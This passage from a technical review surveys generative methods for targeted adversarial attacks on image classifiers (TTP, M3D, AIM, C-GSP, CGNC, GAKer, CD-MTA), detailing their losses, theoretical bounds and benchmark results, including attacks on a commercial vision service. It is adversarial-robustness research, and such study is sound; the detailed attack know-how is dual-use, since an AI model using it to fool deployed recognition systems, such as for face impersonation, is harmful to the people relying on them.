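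The choice of surrogate matters much more than any of these changes to the training. Replacing VGG-16 with DenseNet-169 strengthened plain BIA by 22 points, three times the gain from FACL-Attack or PDCL-Attack. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the standard deviation between runs was up to about 2 points per dataset, so gains of 7 points are probably real. GAMA's 2.5-point gain is doubtful, and the 0.85 points that the teacher adds to PDCL-Attack could easily be chance.

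The strongest evidence for a large gain from a new training objective is NAT's 16-point improvement over LTP on 41 ImageNet models. But Nakka and Alahi tried only VGG-16 as the surrogate, which was the weakest surrogate for LTP. With DenseNet-121, LTP had already reached about 95% on unseen models in Nakka and Salzmann's tests, which leaves NAT much less room to improve results against convolutional networks.

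The teacher has been tested more broadly. It strengthened BIA on the birds, cars and aircraft by 4 to 11 points with each of four surrogates. With DenseNet-169 it lowered accuracy from 29.1% to 21.2%, although the attention module had done slightly better. A better training method can therefore still help when the surrogate is already good.

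## Perturbations that steer an unseen model to one chosen class

A targeted attack has to make the unseen model return one chosen label, such as "fire truck" for pictures of a beach, a dog and a teapot. Simple per-image attacks rarely manage this. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested untargeted and targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet pictures and five networks. Untargeted perturbations made against one network fooled another on 61% to 95% of pictures. Targeted perturbations always produced the target class on the surrogate, the network they were made against, but only on 0% to 4% of pictures on the other networks. The changes were also large, with an average root-mean-square pixel value of about 23, more than a perturbation budget of 16 would allow.

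### The same picture, a different mistake

An untargeted attack only needs to move an image out of the region where a model gives the correct label. Liu and colleagues mapped these regions for a photograph of an anemone fish, on the plane spanned by VGG-16's gradient and one random direction. All five networks had similar boundaries around the correct label, which fits Dong and colleagues' explanation of transfer. Farther out, the networks assigned different wrong labels, and each assigned at most 21 of the 1,000 labels across the plane. An attacker who wants "fire truck" may therefore find no region with that label in the direction that best escapes "anemone fish". The map covers only one photograph, but in the wider test the gradients of different networks were also nearly perpendicular.

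*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) reports both how often an attack causes any error and how often it produces the target class. A targeted momentum attack computed on DenseNet-121 made ResNet-50 mislabel 45.5% of pictures, but only 2.2% received the target class. The paper's own per-image attack trains small classifiers to recognise the target class in the surrogate's intermediate features, then perturbs the picture until these classifiers detect that class. One version caused ResNet-50 to mislabel 81.7% of pictures and produced the target class on 30.9%. Another caused more errors (91.9%) but produced the target class less often (23.4%).

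Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, examined which wrong label the unseen model assigns. If the surrogate classifies an attacked cat as a dog, the unseen model may still classify it correctly, make the same mistake, or make a different one, such as "frog". Most of the errors in their tests were the same mistake. Their datasets had only ten classes, leaving nine possible wrong labels instead of ImageNet's 999, which may explain the apparent conflict with the ImageNet results.

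Two networks with the same architecture and starting weights also made different mistakes on around 20% of STL-10 pictures under a targeted single-step attack. Larger perturbations produced more identical mistakes but didn't reduce the proportion of different ones. Waseda and colleagues explain this with non-robust features, which are patterns that help a model predict a class but mean nothing to people. An attacked picture of a cat may contain some patterns for "dog" and some for "frog", and two models may weigh them differently. If that is right, a targeted attack needs patterns that many models associate with the target class.

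### TTP: imitating pictures of the target class

For targeted attacks, GAP and CDA both train the generator to raise the surrogate's score for the target class. Naseer and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* that this ties the perturbation to the surrogate's class boundaries. Their attack, TTP, trains the generator to make the surrogate's outputs for perturbed pictures similar to its outputs for real pictures of the target class.

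Each round starts with a batch of N source pictures x₁ to x_N, which can show anything, and N pictures u₁ to u_N of the target class. The generator perturbs the source pictures. Let p_i be the surrogate's class probabilities for the perturbed picture x'_i, and q_i its probabilities for u_i. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two such lists are:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_j p_j log(p_j / q_j)

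It is zero when the lists are identical. Swapping p and q generally changes the result, so TTP adds the two directions together:

L = (1/N) Σ_i [ KL(p_i‖q_i) + KL(q_i‖p_i) ]

The second part of the loss applies the same formula to augmented copies. TTP randomly rotates, crops, flips, recolours or greys each source picture, and the generator perturbs the result within the same budget. With p̃_i for the surrogate's probabilities on this perturbed copy, x̃'_i,

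L_aug = (1/N) Σ_i [ KL(p̃_i‖q_i) + KL(q_i‖p̃_i) ]

The target-class pictures are not augmented. Naseer and colleagues reason that an unseen model will process the target's features differently from the surrogate, so patterns that still work after rotation and recolouring are more likely to work on that model too.

The third part, neighbourhood-similarity matching, compares relationships within each batch. With z for the surrogate's logits, TTP builds two tables of cosine similarities:

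S^s_ij = cos( z(x'_i), z(x̃'_j) )

S^t_ij = cos( z(u_i), z(u_j) )

The table S^s compares every perturbed picture with every perturbed augmented copy, and S^t compares the target-class pictures with each other. A softmax turns each row into probabilities, written S̄^s and S̄^t, and the loss is again a KL divergence in both directions:

L_sim = Σ_ij [ S̄^t_ij log(S̄^t_ij / S̄^s_ij) + S̄^s_ij log(S̄^s_ij / S̄^t_ij) ]

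If two fire trucks typically have a similarity of 0.6, this term encourages two perturbed pictures to be about that similar. It also encourages each picture to match its own augmented copy, because the corresponding entries of S^t compare a picture with itself and always equal 1. The signal is probably weak, because cosines lie between −1 and 1, so after the softmax the largest entry in a row is at most 7.4 times the smallest, and usually much less.

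The generator minimises L + L_aug + L_sim. TTP also blurs the generator's output slightly before projecting it into the budget, which discourages very fine noise.

### What the random pairing does

The KL terms compare each perturbed picture with one randomly paired target-class picture. A photograph of a beach may be paired with one fire truck in the first pass over the data and a different one in the next. Naseer and colleagues describe the terms as matching the distribution of perturbed pictures to that of target-class pictures, but the formula doesn't estimate either distribution.

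The generator receives only the beach image, so its perturbation can't depend on which fire truck the loss will compare it with. The average loss is lowest when the perturbed beach produces the one output that is closest, on average, to the outputs for all the fire trucks. If the loss contained only KL(q‖p), that output would be the ordinary average of the target-class probabilities. If it contained only KL(p‖q), that output would be their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1. Because the loss adds the two terms, the best output is a compromise between these two means.

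Suppose there are two target-class pictures and three classes. The surrogate assigns "fire truck", "tow truck" and "school bus" probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 for the first picture and 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25 for the second. The ordinary average is 0.80, 0.07 and 0.14, and the rescaled geometric mean is 0.86, 0.07 and 0.08. The output that minimises the TTP loss is about 0.83, 0.07 and 0.10.

This is the best output for every source picture. The KL terms penalise variety among the perturbed pictures, whereas a loss that really matched distributions would be low if half of them resembled the first truck and half the second. The KL terms push the generator towards a typical response to the target class, and only L_sim pushes it to keep the outputs apart.

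TTP's goal still differs from that of cross-entropy, which would be probabilities of 1, 0 and 0. It preserves some information about which other classes a fire truck resembles, according to the surrogate's outputs. An unseen model's outputs may well reflect the same resemblances, which could help transfer. But surrogates usually classify pictures from their own training set with very high confidence, and TTP takes its target-class pictures from that set, so the two goals may be close in practice.

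### TTP's results on ordinary models

TTP needs a separate generator for each target class. Naseer and colleagues trained each one for 20 passes over 50,000 random ImageNet pictures, with 1,300 pictures of the target class and a perturbation budget of 16. The attacker has to collect those target-class pictures, so the claim they emphasise, that the method needs no labels, is true only of the loss. The main tests used ten classes that Inkawhich and colleagues had picked at random, including "goose", "cannon" and "parachute". For each target, Naseer and colleagues attacked all 49,950 ImageNet validation pictures from other classes.

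The table gives targeted success, averaged over the ten classes. The last two columns differ only in the source pictures. The VGG-19 used here includes batch normalisation, a standard layer that keeps activations in a steady range.

| Surrogate | Unseen model | PGD | DIM | GAP | CDA | TTP, photographs | TTP, paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 1.38% | 15.47% | 71.72% | 73.57% | 81.64% | 84.76% |
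| ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | 0.92% | 9.14% | 58.47% | 64.58% | 78.15% | 73.09% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 1.78% | 9.06% | 47.85% | 54.28% | 68.72% | 71.35% |
| VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | 0.31% | 3.10% | 16.19% | 16.26% | 45.77% | 45.53% |
| VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | 0.20% | 1.02% | 5.89% | 5.73% | 27.18% | 26.72% |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the 2017 method GAP already achieved most of the improvement over PGD and DIM. TTP's loss and training added 8 points to CDA's result on DenseNet-121. TTP helped much more with VGG-19, a poor surrogate for targeted attacks. Against a WideResNet, a ResNet with wider layers, its success rate was 32.63%, compared with 8.35% for CDA.

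PGD and DIM are also weak examples of per-image attacks. In a smaller test, where the source pictures came only from the other nine target classes, a later version of Inkawhich and colleagues' feature attack reached 48.3% from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, compared with 53.73% for CDA and 69.60% for TTP. From VGG-19, the feature attack reached 5.4% and TTP 47.07%.

Using paintings instead of photographs as source pictures made little difference, as with CDA, and neither was consistently better. The target-class pictures were photographs in both cases, so the generator always had examples of that class to imitate.

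Success also varies widely between target classes, which the ten-class average does not show. In a set of 100 target classes, transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 succeeded 95.20% of the time for "lipstick" but 49.59% for "rapeseed". The average over all 100 was 77.48% on DenseNet-121 and 69.55% on VGG-19, 4 and 9 points lower than with the original ten. CDA fell further, to 60.34% and 53.41%.

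Augmentation accounts for much of TTP's success. Generators trained against ResNet-50 made an ordinary VGG-16 choose the target class for 63.5% of pictures without augmentation and 78.8% with it. The gain varied widely by class, with "hippopotamus" rising from 43.9% to 94.9% while "grey owl" stayed at about 57%. Naseer and colleagues tested the other components on a model that is harder to fool, a VGG-16 trained on restyled pictures to make it rely less on texture. There, L alone had more than twice the success rate of GAP and CDA. Blurring helped, augmentation gave a large further gain, and L_sim added a little more. One pass of training with the full method beat 20 passes of GAP or CDA.

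TTP's loss compares the surrogate's outputs whatever they represent, so the surrogate doesn't need to produce class scores. Naseer and colleagues used MoCo, a self-supervised network, and applied the softmax to its features as if they were class scores. The attack transferred better than GAP and CDA did with surrogates trained on labels. It is a little surprising that this works so well, since the features have no natural meaning as probabilities.

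### Similar models and groups of surrogates

Naseer and colleagues found that the success of a targeted attack depends more on how similar the unseen model is to the surrogate than on how weak it is. Perturbations from ResNet-152 transferred better to ResNet-50 than to ResNet-18, although ResNet-18 is the weaker model and one would expect it to be easier to fool in an untargeted attack. Transfer from small ResNets also fell as the unseen ResNet got larger. These results fit the account of shared mistakes, since a weak model may be easy to fool but still make a different mistake from the surrogate.

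The evidence on transfer between model families is less clear. Naseer and colleagues note that perturbations learned on ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121 transfer better to the other than to VGG-19, and suggest that this is because both have skip connections, which carry activations past intervening layers. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, however, success was only 3.5 points higher on DenseNet-121 than on VGG-19. It was also slightly higher on DenseNet-121 than on ResNet-152, which is in the surrogate's own family.

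Similarity between models also can't explain why success depends so much on the direction of transfer. Between VGG-19 and ResNet-50, TTP succeeded on 45.87% of pictures in one direction and 78.15% in the other, although their similarity is the same both ways. Generators trained against some surrogates apparently learn patterns that more models recognise. Attacks from ResNets and DenseNets also transferred better to VGG networks with batch normalisation than to those without it.

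An attacker can depend less on any one surrogate by using several. Liu and colleagues had introduced this idea for per-image attacks, optimising each perturbation against four networks and testing it on a fifth. Targeted success on the unseen network rose from at most 4% to between 11% and 46%, although the average change to the pixels also grew to about 30. Similarity seems to have mattered here too. Success was 38% to 46% on the unseen ResNets, when the surrogates included two other ResNets, but 24% on VGG-16 and 11% on GoogLeNet, when the surrogates included no similar network.

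Naseer and colleagues instead combined surrogates from a single family. Training TTP against VGG-11, VGG-13, VGG-16 and VGG-19 raised success on DenseNet-121 from 45.77% to 71.41%. Training it against four ResNets raised success from 81.64% to 94.39%. So similar surrogates that are individually poor can still help a lot when combined. The researchers suggest that models in the same family respond to different parts of the same class. With "snowmobile" as the target class, a generator trained against DenseNet-121 produced patterns like the machine's blades, and one trained against DenseNet-169 produced something like the pine trees behind it. These two examples are suggestive, but the researchers judged them by eye.

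### M3D: a bound on how far models can disagree

*Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (Zhao, Chu and colleagues, 2022) starts from a bound on how often a targeted attack can fail on an unseen model. Its attack, M3D, is designed to minimise that bound.

Write E(h, t) for the share of adversarial pictures to which model h does not give the target class t, and E(h, h') for the share on which models h and h' disagree. Suppose the surrogate h_s misses the target on 2 of 100 pictures, and the unseen model h_b disagrees with the surrogate on 15. Then h_b can miss the target on at most 17, because it has to go wrong either where the surrogate does or where the two disagree:

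E(h_b, t) ≤ E(h_s, t) + E(h_s, h_b)

The attacker can't measure the last term without access to h_b. Zhao and colleagues replace it with the largest disagreement between any two models in a set H, which contains every classifier that does the task well:

E(h_b, t) ≤ Ê(h_s, t) + max_{h, h' in H} Ê(h, h') + Ω

The hats mean that the attacker measures these quantities on a finite sample of pictures. Ω covers the difference between the sample and pictures in general. Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary for Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, give it as

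Ω = 2R(H) + 2R(H₂) + 2√( log(2/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of pictures and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random noise, and H₂ is the set of all disagreements between pairs of models in H.

The bound rests on several assumptions:

- The unseen model belongs to H. It must do the same task as the surrogate, and do it well.
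- The measure of error obeys the triangle inequality, as in the example with 2 and 15 pictures. Counting disagreements satisfies this, but the cross-entropy that M3D uses in training does not.
- The sample is independent of the generator. Pictures that the generator trained on don't qualify, because it has already adapted to them.
- Ω is small. Zhao and colleagues call it a minor term that training can usually neglect, but large networks can fit random noise very well, so for them it may be anything but minor.

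A bigger problem is that H contains models that disagree on almost every adversarial picture. M3D hit the target on 98.33% of pictures with an ordinary ResNet-50 but on only 0.85% with one adversarially trained ResNet-50. That robust model still classified 72.05% of clean pictures correctly, 4 points below the ordinary one, so it should belong to H. The two models therefore disagreed on at least 97% of the adversarial pictures. With both in H, the bound can't guarantee more than 0.85% success on any model, even though M3D reached 94.39% on DenseNet-121. The bound gives a reason to reduce disagreement, but it doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer.

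### Two surrogates that keep changing

No attacker can search through every good classifier, so M3D looks for disagreements between two, D₁ and D₂. Both start from the same pretrained ImageNet model, and a few steps of extra training make one slightly different from the other. Unlike the surrogates in GAP, CDA and TTP, they keep learning while the generator trains. Zhao and colleagues call them discriminators, and the comparison with a GAN is fair here because the generator and discriminators train against each other.

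Training uses three losses:

- L_a is the cross-entropy of both models' outputs on the perturbed pictures with the target class t.
- L_d is the average distance between the two models' outputs on the same perturbed pictures, (1/N) Σ_i ‖D₁(x'_i) − D₂(x'_i)‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences.
- L_c is the cross-entropy of both models' outputs on clean pictures with the correct labels.

Training alternates between the generator and the surrogates, D₁ and D₂. The generator minimises L_a + L_d, which pushes both surrogates' outputs on perturbed pictures towards the target class and towards each other. The surrogates then minimise L_c − L_d, which pushes those outputs apart while keeping the classification of clean pictures correct. Unlike TTP, this step requires labelled pictures.

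The generator might find a faint texture that makes both models classify an image as "goose". If D₁ can stop using that texture without losing accuracy on clean images, training will push it to do so, because that increases the disagreement between the two models. The generator then has to find another pattern. It should eventually rely on patterns that a classifier can't easily stop using without losing accuracy, and an unseen classifier probably uses those too.

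But two models can capture only some of the disagreements in H, especially when both start from the same network. L_d therefore tends to underestimate the maximum in the bound. Because a low L_d doesn't ensure a low error on unseen models, the evidence for M3D has to come from experiments.

Zhao and colleagues used TTP's test settings and a budget of 16, and took TTP's results from the original paper. In the table, the four networks in "TTP, four surrogates" are from the same family as the surrogate in the first column.

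| Surrogate | Unseen model | TTP | TTP, four surrogates | M3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | 45.77% | 71.41% | 79.46% |
| VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | 27.18% | 50.78% | 68.41% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | 58.90% | 76.96% | 92.73% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 68.72% | 88.81% | 94.23% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | 78.15% | 90.43% | 92.41% |
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 81.64% | 94.39% | 94.39% |

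M3D with two versions of one network matched or beat TTP with four different networks, and the gain was largest with the poorest surrogate. The two methods caused similar numbers of errors overall, so M3D's advantage was that it more often made unseen models predict the intended wrong label.

An ablation with ResNet-50 separates the effect of the second model from that of the disagreement. TTP's results are included for comparison.

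| Unseen model | TTP | One fixed surrogate | Two trainable surrogates, no L_d | M3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 78.15% | 71.26% | 76.86% | 92.41% |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.64% | 81.73% | 85.07% | 94.39% |
| ResNet-152 | 80.56% | 78.36% | 79.51% | 93.85% |
| WideResNet | 78.25% | 78.88% | 80.19% | 93.87% |

Adding a second trainable model gave 1 to 6 points, and adding the disagreement loss gave another 9 to 16. The ablation removes L_d from both sides of the contest at once, so it doesn't reveal which side matters. My guess would be the surrogates' side, but that

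 is only an inference from the losses: L_a already pulls both models towards the same class, which leaves the generator's copy of L_d little to add.

The generator in the column for one fixed surrogate was trained with plain cross-entropy, and presumably with the TTP-style augmentation that Zhao and colleagues describe for M3D. It matched TTP on DenseNet-121 and WideResNet but was 2 points behind on ResNet-152 and 7 points behind on VGG-19. With a good surrogate, much of TTP's lead over CDA may therefore come from augmentation rather than from matching the outputs for real target-class images. This comparison is rough because the two papers' training settings differ in other ways.

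Zhao and colleagues also sent 100 adversarial pictures for each of five targets to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. They counted a success if a label close to the target was among the first ten returned. Depending on the target, M3D succeeded on 23% to 61% of pictures and TTP on 0% to 26%. The highest figure, for "bulldog", is hard to interpret because "dog" counted as a success and more than a tenth of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds. The researchers don't report how often the service returned these labels for the clean pictures. For "grey owl", where chance matches should be rarer, M3D succeeded on 24% and TTP on none.

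### AIM: showing the generator an example

TTP's generator never sees the target-class picture that it has to match. Li, Ma and Jiang (2025), in *AIM*, give it one. Their semantic injection module takes a guiding picture g of the target class, shrinks it to the size of the generator's feature map f, and uses it to adjust the features:

f' = (1 + α(g)) ⊙ f + β(g)

Here α and β are small convolutional layers that turn the guide into a scale and a shift for each position. The generator contains several of these modules. Because it receives the guide, it can target the surrogate's response to that picture instead of a typical response to the class.

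The loss pulls the perturbed picture's logits and intermediate features towards those of the guide and pushes them away from those of the original. The push on the logits can have little effect because it stops once they have moved a distance of 0.2, and changing a label usually requires a much larger move. The features matter more than the logits. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the average success rate over ten models was 16.51% with the logit loss alone, 42.08% with the feature loss alone and 61.51% with both.

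TTP averaged 42.61% in the same test, which used three target classes and a budget of 16. AIM's lead was proportionally largest on three vision transformers, at 20.95% against TTP's 5.83%. Li and colleagues don't report a targeted version that keeps the new losses but omits the module, so it isn't clear how much the guide itself contributes. The choice of guide does matter, since for "grey owl", hand-picked guides gave up to 65.11%, random ones 57.16%, and guides selected by CLIP's scores about 51%. AIM scored below TTP in the 2026 benchmark, where Wang and colleagues report averages of 23.2% for AIM, 29.9% for TTP and 46.8% for M3D.

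Li and colleagues trained a separate AIM generator for each of their three target classes. With this approach, AIM would need 1,000 generators to cover every ImageNet class, as would TTP and M3D, although a generator that takes a guide as input could in principle accept guides from any class.

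## One generator for many target classes

TTP and M3D train a separate generator for each target class, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. *Any Target Can be Offense* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports that training one TTP generator takes 13.1 hours on a single graphics card. Training all 1,000 would therefore take 13,100 hours, or about a year and a half.

A conditional generator avoids this by taking two inputs, the picture x and a description c of the desired class. In each round of training, every picture gets a randomly drawn target, and the generator minimises the average of

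J(x + G_θ(x, c), c)

over pictures and targets. After training, the attacker changes the target by changing c. The description can be a class label, a text embedding or an example picture, and the choice largely decides whether the generator can aim at classes that were not among its training targets.

### A class label

*Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) introduced C-GSP, a generator that takes the target class label as an input. The label is a one-hot vector, with a 1 at the position of the chosen class and 0 everywhere else. A small mapping network turns it into a shorter vector w, and the generator's encoder reduces the picture to a grid of features. C-GSP copies w to every position of the grid as extra channels, so the later layers receive both the picture and the target.

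C-GSP also replaces clipping with a smooth function, δ = ε · tanh(o), where o is the generator's raw output. Unlike clipping, tanh never reduces the gradient quite to zero, so pixels near the edge of the budget still contribute a little to training.

With an Inception-v3 surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16 and eight target classes, one C-GSP generator averaged 51.1% targeted success on six unseen models. Eight single-class CDA generators averaged 45.1%, and eight single-class TTP generators averaged 46.0%. Sharing one network among eight classes doesn't seem to reduce success. However, C-GSP also used the smoother projection and blurred its perturbations during training. Single-class generators could use both techniques, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

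The attack weakens as one generator covers more classes, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of a single network. They therefore split ImageNet into 20 groups of 50 classes and trained a generator for each. Similar classes in one group interfere with each other, so the method favours varied groups by making the probability of a group proportional to the determinant of its similarity matrix. For two classes with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so a pair with a similarity of 0.1 (determinant 0.99) is about five times as likely as a pair with 0.9 (determinant 0.19). The 20 generators averaged 29.1% over all 1,000 classes. The fall from 51.1% only roughly measures how much sharing a generator weakens the attack, because the eight original classes may have been easier than average.

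C-GSP can't target classes it wasn't trained to target. Multiplying a one-hot vector by the mapping network's first layer of weights selects one column of those weights. If a class is never a target during training, training never adjusts its column to produce that class, and the network maps its label to an arbitrary w. In Sun and colleagues' test on 800 such classes, C-GSP's average success rate was below 0.1%, no better than choosing an ImageNet label at random.

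### A text embedding

CGNC, from Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, describes the target with a phrase such as "a photo of a sea lion". CLIP's text encoder turns the phrase into 512 numbers, which enter the generator in two places. A small network condenses them to 16, which CGNC appends to the picture's features at several depths of the encoder, much as C-GSP does with w. The full 512 numbers enter the decoder through two cross-attention layers:

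softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q comes from the image features, K and V come from the text, and d is the dimension of the vectors being compared. The training loss is still cross-entropy with the target label.

Fang and colleagues report that CGNC beat C-GSP on eight target classes by an average of 10.1 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 17.9 points with ResNet-152. However, their C-GSP figures for two of the six unseen models, Inception-v4 and Inception ResNet v2, are 14 to 30 points lower than those in the original C-GSP paper. Their figures for the other four models match the original paper. With the original figures, CGNC's average lead shrinks to 1.7 points with Inception-v3 and 11.4 points with ResNet-152.

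Their ablations are a cleaner comparison because they change the condition within the same basic network. The table shows average success on four unseen models, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate.

| Condition | Without cross-attention | With cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot label | 57.4% | 54.7% |
| Text embedding | 59.2% | 65.4% |

Text alone adds less than 2 points, and most of the gain appears only when the text also enters through cross-attention. It's not obvious why, because cross-attention normally lets each position in a picture draw on different words, but CLIP supplies a single vector for the whole phrase. If each picture attends only to its own phrase, the softmax has one entry, which is always 1, so the layer would pass the same V to every position whatever the picture contains and only supply the text a second time.

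Fang and colleagues also trained the shared generator for five more passes with the text fixed to one class. This raised average success from 52.8% to 60.5% with Inception-v3 and from 58.4% to 62.4% with ResNet-152, which suggests that sharing a generator among eight classes lowers success by roughly 4 to 8 points. Masking random patches of the perturbation during this extra training raised the averages further, to 70.0% and 68.8%. Masking might have helped the shared generator too, so the full gap between these averages and the shared generator's can't be attributed to sharing.

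CGNC works better than C-GSP for larger groups of target classes. With Inception-v3, five CGNC generators covering 200 classes each did about as well as 20 C-GSP generators covering 50 each.

CLIP can encode the name of any class, so CGNC can be given target classes it was not trained on. *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025) tested this by retraining CGNC on 200 ImageNet classes and targeting the other 800. On models other than the surrogate, its success rate never exceeded 2.1%. The retrained version had only 65,000 training images instead of 1.2 million, which probably weakened it in general, but such low rates suggest that it had mostly learned to recognise 200 particular phrases.

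Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*, blame the form of the condition, because a label or a text embedding is a list of numbers with no spatial layout. They found that C-GSP's and CGNC's patterns for "barometer" lacked the pointer and the scale markings. Their attack, 2D-TGAF, gives the class name to the image-generation model Stable Diffusion 2 and uses the model's internal values, which are arranged in a grid like an image, as the condition. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude from their benchmark that labels alone are not enough and that information about what the target class looks like helps a generator.

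### An example picture

An attacker can also show the generator a picture of the target. GAKer, the attack that Sun and colleagues proposed, passes the picture through the frozen surrogate with its last classification layer removed. Two small networks adapt the resulting feature vector, and GAKer combines it with the features of the clean picture in every residual block of the generator. With f for the shortened surrogate, x_t for the target picture and D for 1 minus the cosine similarity, the generator minimises

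D( f(x'), f(x_t) ) + 0.5 · D( f(x' − x), f(x_t) )

The first term pushes the surrogate's features for the attacked picture toward its features for the target picture. The second term does the same for the perturbation alone. Neither term uses a class label, so a picture of any class can serve as the target.

Sun and colleagues trained GAKer on 200 ImageNet classes, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible, and tested it on the remaining 800. The table gives targeted success with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16.

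| Attacked model | 200 training classes | 800 other classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 96.6% | 41.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 83.4% | 23.1% |
| VGG-19 | 82.2% | 26.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.0% | 23.8% |
| ViT | 20.8% | 1.4% |

GAKer can therefore target new classes, but far less reliably than the classes it was trained on. The target pictures were also favourable, because for each new class the researchers drew from ten that a classifier recognised especially well.

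Whether GAKer outperforms single-class generators depends on the surrogate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, GAKer averaged 60.7% across seven unseen models on ten of its training classes, compared with 52.9% for ten separate TTP generators. TTP did better with DenseNet-121 (60.1% to 54.6%) and VGG-19 (28.2% to 15.8%).

### How CD-MTA copies a target's layout

GAKer summarises the whole target picture in one feature vector, which loses much of the information about where things are. CD-MTA (Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Attack), introduced by Gonçalves and colleagues, keeps the layout. One encoder, trained as part of the generator, turns the source and target pictures each into a 56 by 56 grid with 256 channels. This step does not need the surrogate, which the attacker can discard after training.

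The feature injection module then merges the grids. It consists of paired residual blocks, one processing the source and the other the target, and repeats the following operation on the source features z_s:

z_s ← γ(z_t) ⊙ (z_s − μ) / σ + β(z_t)

At each position, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the source features across channels. Small convolutional layers compute the scale γ and the shift β from the target features z_t, separately for each position and channel. Suppose three source channels at one position have the values 4, 2 and 0. Normalising them gives 1.22, 0 and −1.22. If the scales are 0.5, 1 and 1 and the shifts are 0, 3 and 1, the results are 0.61, 3 and −0.22. The second channel, which was average in the source, is now the strongest. The decoder turns the merged grid into a perturbation, which CD-MTA blurs and clips to the budget. AIM injects its guiding picture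 with a similar formula.

CD-MTA's main loss compares the surrogate's intermediate features for the attacked picture and the target picture:

L_feat = 1 − cos( f_ℓ(x'), f_ℓ(x_t) )

CD-MTA's loss is nearly the reverse of BIA's. It pulls the attacked picture's features towards those of a chosen target picture, whereas BIA pushes them away from those of the clean picture. CD-MTA compares the features position by position, so if a train fills the left half of the target picture, the attacked picture should produce train-like features on the left.

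The second loss makes the same comparison in the generator's own encoder E:

L_fr = 1 − cos( E(x'), E(x_t) )

L_fr updates only the injection module and the decoder. If it also updated the encoder, the encoder could lower the loss by giving every picture similar features. The total loss is 10 · L_feat + L_fr. Gonçalves and colleagues call both losses class-agnostic because each is computed only from the features of two pictures, without labels or class scores.

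In the ablations, nearly all of the success on unseen ImageNet models depended on L_feat, and without it success was below 1%. Adding L_fr to L_feat usually raised success by a point or two, although with ResNet-50 as the surrogate it roughly doubled success on two vision transformers, from 4.1% to 8.9% on ViT and from 7.9% to 15.1% on DeiT. In ResNet-50, matching features from the stage with a 14 by 14 grid worked best. Matching the later 7 by 7 stage or the class scores transferred less well to new classes, as would be expected if late layers are specialised for the surrogate's task. The ablations don't test the injection module itself, so it isn't clear how much the preserved layout contributes.

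### Classes that only the generator has not seen

Gonçalves and colleagues trained CD-MTA on the same 200 ImageNet classes as GAKer, using 325 images per class, and tested it on the same 800 other classes. The table shows the average targeted success rate on eight unseen models with a perturbation budget of 16.

| Surrogate | C-GSP | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 19.1% |
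| ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 13.8% | 28.5% |

The average for GAKer with VGG-19 uses Sun and colleagues' own results for the two vision transformers, because the CD-MTA paper lists figures from the wrong columns for those two models.

CD-MTA at least doubled GAKer's average with every surrogate and trained in 72.5 hours, compared with 205 for GAKer on the same type of graphics card. Its success varied greatly between models. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it reached 56.9% on the closely related ResNet-152 but 7.0% on Inception-v3. It is still well behind single-class generators. With the same surrogate, it reached 34.6% on DenseNet-121, whereas TTP reached 79.0% in Sun and colleagues' test of ten classes.

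Gonçalves and colleagues also aimed 40,000 attacked pictures at the 800 new classes and checked which classes the models assigned to the misclassified ones. With CGNC and GAKer, about 30% of these were assigned to one of the 200 training classes. Random noise gave about 20%, which matches those classes' share of the labels, and CD-MTA was close to that. The older generators apparently steer pictures toward training classes when given a new target.

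However, these 800 classes are new only to the generator, because the surrogates had trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. GAKer uses the surrogate both to supply the training loss and to encode the target picture during the attack. Gonçalves and colleagues rightly criticise the second use, and CD-MTA avoids it, but CD-MTA's generator still learned from the features of a surrogate trained on every test class. The ImageNet results therefore show that a generator can use an example picture to target a class it hasn't trained on, provided the surrogate has. A stricter test would train the surrogate on only the generator's 200 training classes.

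A per-image attack can already target any class in the surrogate's label set without training a generator, so for those classes a conditional generator mainly offers speed.

### Seven datasets the surrogate has not seen

CD-MTA's tests on other datasets come closer to using classes that are new to both the generator and the surrogate, which were trained only on ImageNet. The attacked classifiers were trained on the seven datasets used to test BIA. These tests are "cross-domain" in the strict sense, because the attacker has no model trained on the unseen model's kind of data. The attacker still needs one picture of the target class. Gonçalves and colleagues consider this realistic because in face recognition, for example, an impersonator would know whom to imitate and could find a photograph.

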